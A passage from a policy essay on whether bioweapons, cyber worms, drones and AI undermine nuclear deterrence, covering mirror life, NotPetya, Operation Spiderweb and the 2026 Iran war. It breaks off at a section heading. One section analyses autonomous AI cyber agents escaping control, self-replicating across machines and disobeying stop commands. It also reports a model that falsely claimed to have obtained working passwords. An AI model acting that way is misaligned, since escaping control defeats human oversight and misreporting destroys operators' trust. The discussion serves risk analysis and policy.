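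Those forces would also be among the last to suffer. A missile submarine on patrol is cut off for two months or more, and small crews run the missile silos. The Covid-19 pandemic was a partial test. In the spring of 2020 an outbreak infected more than 1,200 of the roughly 4,800 people aboard the American aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and kept it out of action for about two months. The commander of US nuclear forces said early on that the pandemic had not affected the forces' ability to do their job. Covid-19 was far less deadly than smallpox, and a worse disease might eventually leave too few healthy people to relieve the crews. But that would take months, during which the missiles would remain usable.

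The disease may also spread back to the attacker. In 1942 Japanese troops in China advanced into areas that their own side had contaminated with germs. A Japanese prisoner later told American interrogators that more than 10,000 soldiers had fallen ill and 1,700 had died. In 1971 smallpox infected ten people in the Soviet port of Aralsk and killed three. A former senior Soviet health official later attributed the outbreak to a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea, though the evidence is incomplete. A government could vaccinate its whole population before an attack, but this would warn the enemy, and allies and trading partners would remain exposed.

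In Ellsberg's terms, a contagious weapon barely changes S, the harm a country suffers if it strikes first. The victim can still retaliate in full, and the attacker may also have to fight an epidemic. A government that fears attack therefore gains nothing by releasing germs before its rival does.

Biological agents that do not spread from person to person are more usable, because an attacker could aim them at a port or an air base with less risk to its own population. They would still act more slowly than bombs and would leave a missile in its silo undamaged.

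Contagious weapons are still dangerous. A government facing defeat might release one in revenge, and a terrorist group might not care where the disease spread. But the danger in those cases comes from the damage the weapon does and the kind of people who might use it, rather than from pressure on cautious governments to strike first.

### Restraint before the weapon exists

The most ambitious recent attempt to prevent a biological danger concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail to detect it too.

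In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread beyond anyone's control. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, describes the 299-page technical report that accompanied the warning. The bacterium could use fewer of the nutrients around it, but the scientists concluded that a sufficiently robust one might still thrive. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* gives a similar estimate and adds that the work would need extensive investment.

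Some of the scientists were arguing against their own earlier plans. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, had worked towards making mirror cells before she came to fear the consequences. She and her co-authors, two of them Nobel laureates, asked that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

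The response came quickly, even though the technology does not exist yet. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss limits. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on making mirror cells and that two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, refused to pay for such work. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

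The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bars federal money for creating mirror organisms, in a footnote to a wider ban on research that makes germs more dangerous. Federal agencies have until January 2027 to publish detailed rules. The policy cannot stop a laboratory that takes no federal money, although the laboratory may lose access to future grants if it breaks the policy's standards. A full ban would need new legislation, according to the policy. It also does not restrict purely computational research unless that research involves a country or institution on a U.S. list of concern.

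The Biological Weapons Convention already bans making a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but it does not forbid a scientist from making the same organism out of curiosity. Think Global Health published an argument that scientists' self-restraint must become durable policy, because a determined person would be hard to stop once the technology was ready.

Researchers disagree about how much of the work leading up to a mirror cell to restrict. Mirror-image molecules cannot reproduce, and they may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. *Mirror Life* (2025), a science blog post, cites two articles in *Nature* from September 2025 on whether and how to limit this research. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop on the technical steps towards a living mirror cell and how to govern them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends beginning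 with a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

A mirror bacterium would be an even worse first-strike weapon than smallpox, since it might threaten its makers as much as their enemies. This risk would deter only people who believed in it, and in the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn that some might reject the science or assume they could control the organism as a weapon. They expect few reliable warning signs and think containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

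Kalra and colleagues want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying, and to work openly with China as well as with allies. A Cold War strategist would have advised differently about missiles, where such one-sided restraint could be dangerous because a rival might gain the ability to disarm the side that held back. But a country that answered a rival's mirror bacteria with its own would be no safer and would have created a second source of the same catastrophe. That removes the usual reason for an arms race, at least among governments that share the scientists' view of the danger. A government that thought it had secretly protected its own population might reason differently. Kalra and colleagues expect openness to build trust and reduce miscalculation. They consider secrecy destabilising, and also unworkable because the materials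 and scientific skills are available around the world.

### NotPetya

Computer worms spread around the world in minutes or hours, while germs act too slowly to be useful in a surprise attack. The most expensive worm so far was NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released on 27 June 2017.

The attackers targeted Ukraine, where Russia had been backing a war in the east since 2014. They hid the worm in an update to tax software that most Ukrainian companies used. It scrambled the files on each computer and displayed a fake ransom demand. The attackers had built no working way to restore the files. Banks, hospitals, government offices and the national postal service lost their systems, and staff at the Chernobyl nuclear site had to check radiation levels by hand.

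Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine used the same tax software, and the worm spread through their internal networks to the rest of the world. The Danish shipping company Maersk, which then carried about a fifth of the world's container trade, had to reinstall some 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. It estimated its losses at up to $300 million. FedEx lost about $400 million, and the American drug maker Merck put its damage at $1.4 billion. The worm even reached Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft.

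A White House estimate put the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, give a combined figure of more than $14 billion for NotPetya and WannaCry, a worm that had spread the month before and that Western governments attributed to North Korea. These totals are rough because many victims never published their losses and there is no agreed way to count lost business.

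It is still unclear whether the attackers intended the worldwide damage. They must have known that foreign companies worked in Ukraine and used its tax software. But they gained nothing obvious from crippling a Danish shipping line, and even less from crippling a Russian oil company. They may have misjudged how far the worm would spread, or they may not have cared.

Governments responded slowly and mildly to the 2017 NotPetya attack. Security researchers suspected Russia within days, but the United States and Britain did not formally blame the Russian military until February 2018, nearly eight months later. Russia denied responsibility. The United States added sanctions in March, and in 2020 it charged six Russian officers, none of whom has stood trial. No government is known to have retaliated with force or with a comparable cyberattack.

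The attack's legal status was also in doubt. Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023, finding that the exclusion did not cover a cyberattack on a company outside any military conflict.

NotPetya did little to test nuclear deterrence because it killed nobody directly and did not affect any country's ability to retaliate. A cyberattack on nuclear command systems would be a more serious test. But NotPetya did show that a state could cause billions of dollars in damage in countries with which it was at peace and face fairly mild consequences. If that encourages other states to accept similar risks, one of them may eventually release a worm that shuts down hospitals for weeks, and the victims may respond with less restraint.

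### AI agents that copy themselves

NotPetya followed fixed instructions, but Dubber and Lazar worry about weapons that would plan their own actions. They define a military AI cyber agent as a fully autonomous AI system that plans and carries out cyber operations, and they argue that one that escaped its owner's control could do catastrophic damage even if it were far from superintelligent.

They first contrast software agents with armed robots. A robot that goes out of control needs fuel, ammunition and repairs, so it soon stops, and they compare such an event to an industrial accident. Software needs none of these. An agent that copied itself onto computers in many countries would survive the loss of any one of them, and it might split itself so that each machine held only a part. If defenders missed a single working group of machines, the agent could spread again.

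Dubber and Lazar expect governments to build such agents because threatening to cut off another country's electricity, water or fuel is a powerful form of coercion. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate by itself if an enemy destroyed the government or cut it off from the internet. Fear of falling behind could push states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

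A dead hand, which threatens automatic retaliation, deters only if the enemy knows about it and believes the threat. But cyber weapons usually depend on flaws that the victim has not noticed and can repair once it learns of them, so a state that demonstrated its dead hand would help its enemy disarm it. An agent that kept finding new flaws would partly avoid this problem, though outsiders would still have to take its abilities on trust.

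Dubber and Lazar consider the objection that AI agents are too fragile to work without people. They reply that computer networks are easier for an agent to interpret than a battlefield because machines exchange messages in standard formats, and that much simpler worms have already caused havoc. They conceded in 2025 that the weakest point was the final stage, in which the agent decides on its own how to use the access it has gained. They also knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent.

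Later evidence on autonomy gives more support to Dubber and Lazar's argument. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to target about thirty organisations. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. It also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. AI agents have become much better at long tasks since then, so fragility is a weaker objection now than when Dubber and Lazar answered it.

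Dubber and Lazar are less convincing in their reply to a second objection, that a capable AI model is far larger than an ordinary worm. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a 500-gigabyte model takes more than an hour to copy, while a worm of a few hundred kilobytes takes a few thousandths of a second. They reply that thieves have stolen hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without anyone noticing in time. But unlike stolen files, a copied model has to run, and a large one needs specialised chips that few computers have.

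If the number of copies doubled every hour, one agent could in theory become more than 16 million in a day, but it would run out of suitable machines long before then. A fairly small number of companies own most of these machines, and they pay for the electricity and watch how customers use the chips. Dubber and Lazar suggest that an agent could install itself fully only on idle or neglected machines and leave tiny helper programs elsewhere. They admit that a model spread over many distant computers would run slowly and unreliably, but call this an engineering problem that a well-resourced state might solve within a few years. Smaller and more efficient models would make it easier. Even so, the supply of chips limits how far AI agents can spread, whereas NotPetya could run on any office computer.

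States' behaviour also gives some reason to doubt that they want weapons that spread freely. American agencies revealed in 2024 that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. It relied on stolen logins and standard administrative tools rather than a worm. A government that wants to threaten a rival's power grid in a future crisis has good reason to stay hidden and keep control, and free replication makes both harder. The risk that Dubber and Lazar describe seems more likely to come from a careless state or from an agent that escapes during development.

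Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would help. Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and inspectors could not examine one without learning the flaws it exploits, which would make it worthless to its owner. Code also leaks, and NotPetya spread partly through a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Dubber and Lazar prefer to limit the damage by dividing infrastructure networks into sections and keeping manual controls and paper records. These precautions would also be useful against ordinary worms, and unlike a ban, they do not depend on a rival's promises.

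### Blame and recall

Retaliation deters only attackers who expect to be identified. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* points out that a country launching nuclear missiles could not expect to stay anonymous, because satellites would detect the launch and scientists could analyse the debris. It warns that AI may produce weapons that are much harder to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons.

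Investigators have a mixed record of tracing such attacks to their source. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI took nearly seven years to name a suspect, an American government scientist who had just killed himself. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. Worms can be easier to trace, because a worm that spreads widely leaves copies of itself on thousands of victims' computers. But attackers can plant false clues. The Russian hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea made their software look North Korean.

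Suppose a country that attacks a state with secure nuclear forces would normally lose 90 to retaliation. If the attacker thinks the victim has only a one-in-five chance of identifying it, its expected loss drops to 18, slightly less than the 20 it would lose by launching a successful disarming strike in the earlier example. But a disarming strike also protects the attacker by destroying weapons that might have hit it, while an anonymous epidemic or worm leaves those weapons in place. Anonymity therefore lowers the expected loss from unprovoked aggression, but gives a government that fears attack no reason to go first.

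Mistaken blame is the greater danger in a crisis. A government that found a worm in its power grid during a military standoff would probably suspect its rival, even if the worm had come from a third country or had been meant for someone else. Gathering evidence might take months, and the worm's owner might be unwilling to admit responsibility or not know how far it had spread.

Diplomats have dealt with the problem of recall before in sea mines, which don't multiply as self-replicating weapons do but keep sinking ships after their owners have made peace. A 1907 Hague convention required floating mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control, and required governments to clear the mines they had laid once a war was over.

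A worm's designers can build in similar limits. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium plant. Its makers lost control of where it spread, and it reached about 100,000 computers, but it did harm only where it found the particular machinery it was designed to attack. It was also set to stop spreading on a fixed date in 2012. NotPetya had no such limits. WannaCry stopped spreading mainly because a British researcher, studying the worm on the day it appeared, triggered a switch in its code without at first realising what it would do.

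Germs have no kill switch. A treatment or vaccine may protect people, but nobody can recall a germ once it is released, and it may change as it spreads. After a ceasefire, leaders would face new victims every day and would have to persuade each other that nobody had broken the agreement.

A settlement would be even harder to reach if an AI agent had escaped its owner's control. Deterrence depends on an opponent that weighs threats and changes its behaviour in response, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* doubts that an uncontrolled AI system would do so. The agent's former owner could promise to stop the attack but could not keep the promise. A stop command would help if the agent still obeyed it. But an enemy that discovered the command could use it to switch off the weapon at the start of a war, so the owner has a reason to keep the command secret or not build one in.

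## Drone attacks on nuclear forces

A small drone carrying a little explosive can destroy a parked bomber, whereas an epidemic or a computer worm leaves an enemy's missiles and bombers in working order. In June 2025 Ukraine and Israel each launched drones from inside an enemy's territory to destroy weapons on the ground. Eight years earlier, Altmann and Sauer had predicted that swarms of autonomous drones would make surprise attacks more tempting. The two operations test that prediction only partly, because neither is known to have used fully autonomous swarms.

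### Why swarms might reward attacking first

Altmann and Sauer argued that uncrewed weapons lower the political risk of using force, especially in democracies, because they keep a state's own soldiers out of danger. They added that these weapons can be cheap. In 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 micro-drones called Perdix, which it hoped to 3D-print in large batches and release from other aircraft. Their third point was that a swarm can overwhelm a defence because it can attack from many directions at once and keep going after losing some of its members.

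Suppose a truck releases 30 drones together, three kilometres from an airfield. At 90 kilometres an hour, they arrive in two minutes. A gun that needs ten seconds for each drone can shoot down 12 in that time, so 18 get through, and 6 would get through even with a second gun.

Drones this small can carry only a few hundred grams, which Altmann and Sauer thought was enough to kill a political leader or damage an antenna, sensor or air intake. They accepted that a cheap weapon is not necessarily more likely to be used and that none of their three points was radically new, but they argued that the three points together gave states a strong incentive to attack first.

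The first two reasons reduce the attacker's losses in any attack, whether or not it comes first. Only the third favours the side that moves first, and only if the swarm can destroy weapons that would otherwise be used to retaliate. In the earlier example, saving some money and a few aircrews would barely reduce the attacker's loss of 90, whereas destroying the retaliatory forces could reduce it to 20.

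Altmann and Sauer also claimed that the possibility of such an attack could be destabilising, because it would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous and distrustful. This could happen even if an attacker had little confidence that drones could disarm a nuclear power. They did not expect escalation where only one side had such weapons. Their other main worry was automated escalation, in which rival swarms react to each other faster than people can intervene.

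### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the SBU, Ukraine's security service, attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones of a type steered by video. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the military intelligence publisher Janes, describes 18 months of planning, during which Ukrainian agents smuggled drones and explosives into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on trucks. Kateryna Bondar's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), adds that the truck drivers were Russians who did not know what they were carrying. The drivers parked near the bases at set times. The cabin roofs opened by remote control, the drones took off, and the trucks then blew up.

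The drones struck four bases. The most distant, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. A fifth attack, on Ukrainka in the far east, failed because the explosives went off on the way.

Ukraine launched the smuggled drones near the airfields so that they would start inside Russia's defences. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), those defences had become much better at stopping the larger, slower drones that Ukraine flew across the border. Bondar estimates that each smuggled drone cost between $600 and $1,000.

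Published accounts disagree about how much the drones did on their own. They used ArduPilot, free autopilot software that keeps a drone steady and can fly it along a set route. Pilots outside Russia watched the video and sent commands over Russia's mobile phone network. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and carried on with the help of artificial intelligence, and that their warheads detonated automatically at the assigned target.

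CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, by Bondar's colleagues Masao Dahlgren and Lachlan MacKenzie, goes further, stating that drones found and struck targets independently. Bondar knew of no public confirmation of this, and CEPA found no direct evidence, though both thought image-recognition software might have helped in the last seconds of flight. Winberg's *We have the technology* concludes from material the SBU released that pilots steered the drones onto their targets.

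Most of the evidence therefore suggests that Spiderweb was a remotely piloted attack with some automatic backup. A drone that continues to a target that a person has already chosen is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. Spiderweb confirmed that a state can attack part of a nuclear force cheaply, by surprise and without risking pilots. The attack did not require autonomy, at least against parked aircraft within reach of a working phone network. If Russia responds by cutting mobile service around its bases, autonomy will be more useful to the next attacker.

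### Counting the aircraft

Ukraine's claims were much higher than anyone else's. Dahlgren and MacKenzie cite the Ukrainian figures in the table. The American figures come from officials who spoke to Reuters, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025). The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* took its higher figure from drone footage and its lower one from satellite images. The Independent's *Ukraine's drone attack on Russian warplanes was a serious blow* reports the Russian statement.

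| Who counted | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian government | 41 | at least 13 |
| US officials | about 20 | 10 or 11 |
| Janes | 14, and possibly 8 more | 12 |
| The Insider | up to 23 | 15 |
| Russian government | "several" | no figure |

Estimates of the number of aircraft destroyed are fairly close. Janes compared video of the attack with satellite images from before and after it, and identified seven Tu-95 bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and one transport plane as destroyed. Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* also puts the number of bombers destroyed at 11. Janes' full list has 22 aircraft, but eight of them were only possibly damaged, so some accounts are wrong to describe all 22 as destroyed or heavily damaged.

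Of the aircraft destroyed, only the seven Tu-95s belonged to Russia's long-range nuclear force. The Tu-22M3 has a shorter range, and New START did not count it. *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, an article in the newsletter Missile Matters, puts the long-range force at about 700 missiles and bombers, so Ukraine destroyed about 1 per cent of it. Ukraine's figure of 34 per cent referred only to aircraft that carry cruise missiles, and it included damaged aircraft as well as destroyed ones.

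Bombers are also the nuclear forces Russia would rely on least in a nuclear war. They are slow to launch, take hours to reach their targets and sit on a few bases. Missile Matters argues that Russia's second-strike capability depends on its submarines and mobile land-based missiles, and Ukraine attacked neither. It also argues that destroying a missile submarine in port would have been a far more serious step. A submarine's steel hull would be much harder for a small drone to damage than a bomber full of fuel.

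The losses hurt Russia more in its war against Ukraine. The same aircraft and crews fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, and some of the bombers were already fueled when the drones arrived. Russia can't replace the bombers because production of both types ended after the Soviet Union broke up.

### Russia's response

Russia's doctrine allows nuclear use if an enemy attack on critical military sites disrupts the ability of Russia's nuclear forces to respond. Dahlgren and MacKenzie judged that Spiderweb met this condition. That reading seems too broad, since a force that has lost 1 per cent of its missiles and bombers can still respond.

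Russia did not use or openly threaten to use nuclear weapons. Its deputy foreign minister urged the United States and Britain to help stop further escalation, and Putin told Trump that Russia would retaliate. According to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, Russia then attacked Kyiv with 400 drones and 40 missiles, all conventional. There was no public sign that Russia had changed the readiness of its nuclear forces.

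Dahlgren and MacKenzie point out that Russia had also reacted quietly in 2023, when Ukraine destroyed Tu-22M3s with its own drones, but was more threatening when it thought the West was involved in an attack. After strikes on Russian early-warning radars in May 2024, Russia warned the United States of an "asymmetrical" response. After Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia that November, Russia launched a new nuclear-capable intermediate-range missile at Ukraine.

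The Foreign Affairs essay concludes that nuclear deterrence is failing to prevent conventional attacks. It warns that a government that makes nuclear threats and does not carry them out may lose credibility or feel pressure to prove that it was serious. But it also acknowledges that Russia has not attacked NATO territory and that NATO has increased its aid to Ukraine in careful steps. Nuclear weapons still seem to restrain countries that could destroy each other.

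Russia's restraint after Ukraine's drone attack on its bombers is weak evidence about a crisis between nuclear powers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed the drones with a disarming strike, so Russia had no reason to fear for the rest of its force or to use it before losing it. Moscow would see an American drone attack on its bombers quite differently, because it might be the start of a larger attack. Altmann and Sauer's limit applies only partly, since Russia has plenty of drones of its own, but the nuclear imbalance was as great as any they described.

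Ukraine has kept attacking Russia's bombers. The Daily Beast's *Putin Humiliated as His Irreplaceable Bombers Go Up in Flames* reports that long-range drones wrecked two more Tu-95s at the Engels-2 base in July and August 2026. Again, no nuclear escalation followed. Attrition this slow gives Russia time to adapt, whereas a first strike would have to destroy nearly all of its nuclear forces at once.

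Some Chinese military writers had considered drone attacks on nuclear forces before Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Imposing Costs in the Indo-Pacific* describes Chinese writing about using large numbers of drones to overwhelm mobile missile launchers, including nuclear ones, before they can fire. Other Chinese academics doubted that drones could reach such remote places. The paper says Spiderweb probably settled the matter in favour of the idea, but the operation showed only that drones can reach remote targets. An attacker would also have to find the mobile launchers, whereas the Ukrainians knew where the bombers were parked.

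### Israel's drones inside Iran

On 13 June 2025, twelve days after Spiderweb, Israel used smuggled drones at the start of a much larger attack on Iran. FDD's *Israel’s Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of ‘Operation Rising Lion’* (2025) reports that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had spent months bringing parts for hundreds of small drones into Iran in suitcases, trucks and shipping containers. ProPublica, which interviewed ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials, reports that at three in the morning about 70 commandos inside Iran used drones and missiles to attack air defences and ballistic missile launchers.

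Ukraine's operation ended with the drone strikes, while Israel's prepared the way for nearly 200 aircraft to attack more than 100 targets. According to the officials, all the aircraft returned. *Special Operations by Israel and Ukraine Were Immediate Tactical Successes*, an article from JINSA, a Washington institute that favours close ties with Israel, reports that drones destroyed missile launchers at a base near Tehran before Iran could use them.

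This was much closer to a first strike, since the drones hit the weapons Iran would have used to retaliate. Two days earlier, Iran had said it was ready to respond to any attack immediately with hundreds of ballistic missiles. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Edition* (2025) suggests that Iran could carry out only part of that plan because it had lost so many launchers. Drones had thus reduced the retaliation an attacker faced for striking first, much as Altmann and Sauer had feared.

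The drones succeeded only in part. Piloted aircraft did most of the damage, and Iran still fired hundreds of missiles at Israel over the next twelve days. Because Iran had no nuclear weapons, Israel could accept some retaliation from conventional missiles, but an attacker facing nuclear missiles might not survive a similar failure. Israel's attack was mainly preventive, meant to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon later.

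Both operations took a long time to prepare, so a government can't improvise one in a sudden crisis. But drones already hidden in an enemy's country may make a crisis worse. Their owner has a reason to use them early, because a police search could find them at any moment. A government that finds one truckload of drones can't tell how many others are parked near its bases. It might put its missiles on higher alert, and the other side would have to decide what that meant. Neither operation is known to have led to this kind of escalation. The Ukrainian trucks passed Russian security checks unnoticed. Iran had prepared for an Israeli attack and said it had arrested several Mossad agents beforehand, but it did not stop the drones.

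### The war with Iran in 2026

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, American forces used one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets and explode, in combat for the first time. The drones were copies of an Iranian design and cost about $35,000 each. Business Standard's *What is LUCAS?* (2026) quotes an American official as saying that they could coordinate in swarms while people stayed in the decision-making loop. Such coordination is closer to what Altmann and Sauer imagined than anything in Spiderweb, though still short of full autonomy.

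Iran could not match American air power, so it attacked what the aircraft depend on. Scanlon (2026), in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower*, reports that Iran hit radars, satellite communications and aircraft at at least seven American bases in the first month of the fighting. The damaged aircraft included five refuelling tankers and a radar plane that directs other aircraft. By late March Iran was launching over 90 per cent fewer missiles and drones than at the start, but it concentrated the remainder on such targets. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, told Scanlon that the choice of targets looked deliberate.

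Iran said it had destroyed a large early-warning radar in Qatar, built to detect ballistic missiles at very long range. Soha's *Điều nguy hiểm đến từ việc radar cảnh báo tên lửa*, a Vietnamese report from the time, notes that a drone had been aimed at the radar but that neither the United States nor Qatar had confirmed the damage. It adds that American satellites can also detect launches, so the United States would still have had warning without the radar. Still, a government with fewer ways to check an alarm is more likely to believe a false one. In a war between nuclear powers, the loss of such a radar could also look like the start of a nuclear attack.

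Missiles did much of the damage in this war, so it is hard to say how much drones added. Both sides also exaggerate. On 13 November Iran claimed to have hit an American radar in Bahrain, and the US military replied that it had shot down two drones (The Express Tribune's *Iran 'hits US radar' in Bahrain* (2026)).

The war gave clearer support to the claim that even an unreliable threat creates distrust. Between 9 and 15 March, security forces at Barksdale, a base in Louisiana for B-52s that can carry nuclear weapons, saw several waves of 12 to 15 unidentified drones over sensitive areas, including the flight line. 45eNord.ca's *Les États-Unis ont combattu des incursions de drones sur des bases clés* (2026) cites a confidential briefing, according to which the drones resisted jamming and their operators might have been testing the base's reactions. Nobody has publicly identified the operators.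 The drones attacked nothing, but the base had to close its flight line.

In the autumn the United States moved a dozen B-1 bombers across an ocean from RAF Fairford, an air base in England, because of a suspected plot. In woods beside the base, British police arrested five men who had three vans and some barrels of fuel. American officials said they had intelligence that Iran planned to attack the aircraft with drones and other devices. Hindustan Times' *Suspected Iranian Drone Plot Raises Security Questions at U.K. Bases*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports that security officials doubted Iran could carry out anything like Spiderweb.

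B-1s no longer carry nuclear weapons, so the episode did not affect the American nuclear deterrent, but it showed how a government may react when it fears for its bombers. The United States flew them out of reach. Moving bombers this way reduces the temptation on both sides to strike first, but a rival that saw nuclear bombers take off in a crisis might not know whether they were fleeing or attacking.

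### The case that drones can calm a crisis

Some of the properties that worry Altmann and Sauer could also help keep the peace. The best-supported argument is that states are less likely to escalate when the aircraft they lose has no crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Trump approved a retaliatory strike, then cancelled it, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In war games that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg published in 2022, security professionals who had lost a drone escalated less than those who had lost a crewed aircraft.

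Altmann and Sauer cite other war games, which suggested that leaders use force more readily when they have uncrewed systems. Both findings may be right. Leaders may send drones where they would not send pilots and then care less when they lose them, which would make incidents more frequent but less severe.

A government's response to a drone attack probably depends more on what the drone destroys than on the use of a drone. After a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets. Russia reported no casualties from Spiderweb, which may have made a restrained response easier. Even if losing an uncrewed aircraft is less escalatory than losing a crewed one, that does not reassure a government whose nuclear forces are the target.

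Drones can also watch a border or a ceasefire line without risking an observer's life. A government that can see its neighbour's troops in their barracks has less reason to fear a surprise attack. International monitors flew unarmed drones over the front in eastern Ukraine from 2014. They recorded many ceasefire violations but could not stop Russia from invading in 2022. The same cameras can find targets, so their effect depends on who receives the pictures.

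The third argument is that cheap drones make cheap defences possible. The Foreign Affairs essay favours deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail. It recommends protecting nuclear bases with inexpensive short-range defences like those Ukraine has built. Like interceptors around missile silos, these defences protect a state's ability to retaliate without weakening its rival's.

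### Protecting the bases

Existing defences are expensive compared with the drones. The US Army's Coyote interceptor costs about $130,000, according to CSIS, and the 117 Spiderweb drones together may have cost less than one Coyote. But 117 Coyotes would cost about $15 million, a small part of the price of one B-1. Having to protect every base all the time is a harder problem than the cost. If the United States spread the 690 Coyotes it bought in 2025 evenly over 30 bases, each would have 23, fewer than the average of 29 drones Ukraine launched at each base it hit.

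Ukraine's small interceptor drones are far cheaper, and the country now supplies drone defences to Gulf states. The US Air Force says it is buying new systems and training specialists to use them. After one of two incursions early in the war with Iran, the command responsible for defending North America sent a mobile kit to a base that could not deal with the drones alone.

Laws can be as much of an obstacle as equipment. In Britain only police and prison officers may jam or shoot down a drone over public land, so soldiers must wait until it crosses the fence. In the example of the truck three kilometres away, waiting would use up nearly all of the two minutes. British military sites had more than 250 drone incidents in 2025, twice as many as the year before. The government is changing the law and has announced about £470 million for security at its bases. Dahlgren and MacKenzie found a similar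 problem in the United States, where several departments and local governments share the authority to act.

Russia moved bombers further east after Spiderweb, and JINSA notes that a mission against Ukraine could then take 23 hours in a Tu-95. The move may have created a new weakness by concentrating the bombers at Ukrainka, an airfield that Ukrainian trucks failed to reach in 2025. Antena 3's *De ceva vreme, Ucraina distruge „discret” flota de bombardiere strategice ale Rusiei*, a Romanian report, reproduces an analyst's count of 39 Tu-95s and 11 larger Tu-160s there, based on satellite images taken on 11 September 2026. That would be most of Russia's long-range fleet. Ukrainka is much safer from drones flown out of Ukraine, but its distance does not protect it from drones smuggled into Russia.

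Hangars would help protect bombers from drones, though large bombers need very large hangars and a missile can still break through the roof. Hangars would also make arms control harder. The Federation of American Scientists hopes that satellite images could replace inspectors for counting bombers, but bombers under a roof would not appear in those images. The two sides could agree to open the doors or roll the aircraft out at set times, but each would then expose its bombers at times its rival knew.

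The Foreign Affairs essay also proposes that states promise not to attack nuclear sites with conventional weapons. India and Pakistan already have such an agreement and exchange lists of the protected facilities every New Year's Day. The proposal would extend the promise to military nuclear sites everywhere. Altmann and Sauer considered a narrower version, in which the leading powers would bar autonomous weapons from attacking nuclear forces, but thought that none of them would give up so much military capability. They preferred a general ban on autonomous weapons, which would not have covered Spiderweb because pilots flew its drones.

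A promise not to attack nuclear forces would be hard to keep when the same aircraft also fight conventional wars, as Russia's bombers do. Ukraine would be unlikely to agree to spare aircraft that bomb its cities just because they could also carry nuclear weapons. The United States has partly separated the two roles by converting its B-1 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. If Russia did the same with some of its bombers, it could ask its enemies not to attack the others, but it would lose the protection it hoped to gain from their uncertainty about which bombers were nuclear.

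## AI and the search for hidden missiles and submarines

Ukraine's drones were able to destroy Russian bombers because the aircraft were parked in the open at known bases. For retaliation, nuclear powers rely mainly on weapons that an attacker can't find, above all missile submarines at sea. Russia and China also have missiles that move on trucks. Some analysts think AI could help a state find these hidden weapons and destroy them before anyone could fire them.

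Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large lead in AI could make such a first strike feasible by the mid-2030s. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence would probably survive. The two sides largely agree about the obstacles but disagree about whether an attacker could overcome them faster than its rival could respond.

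### How an AI lead could pay for a first strike

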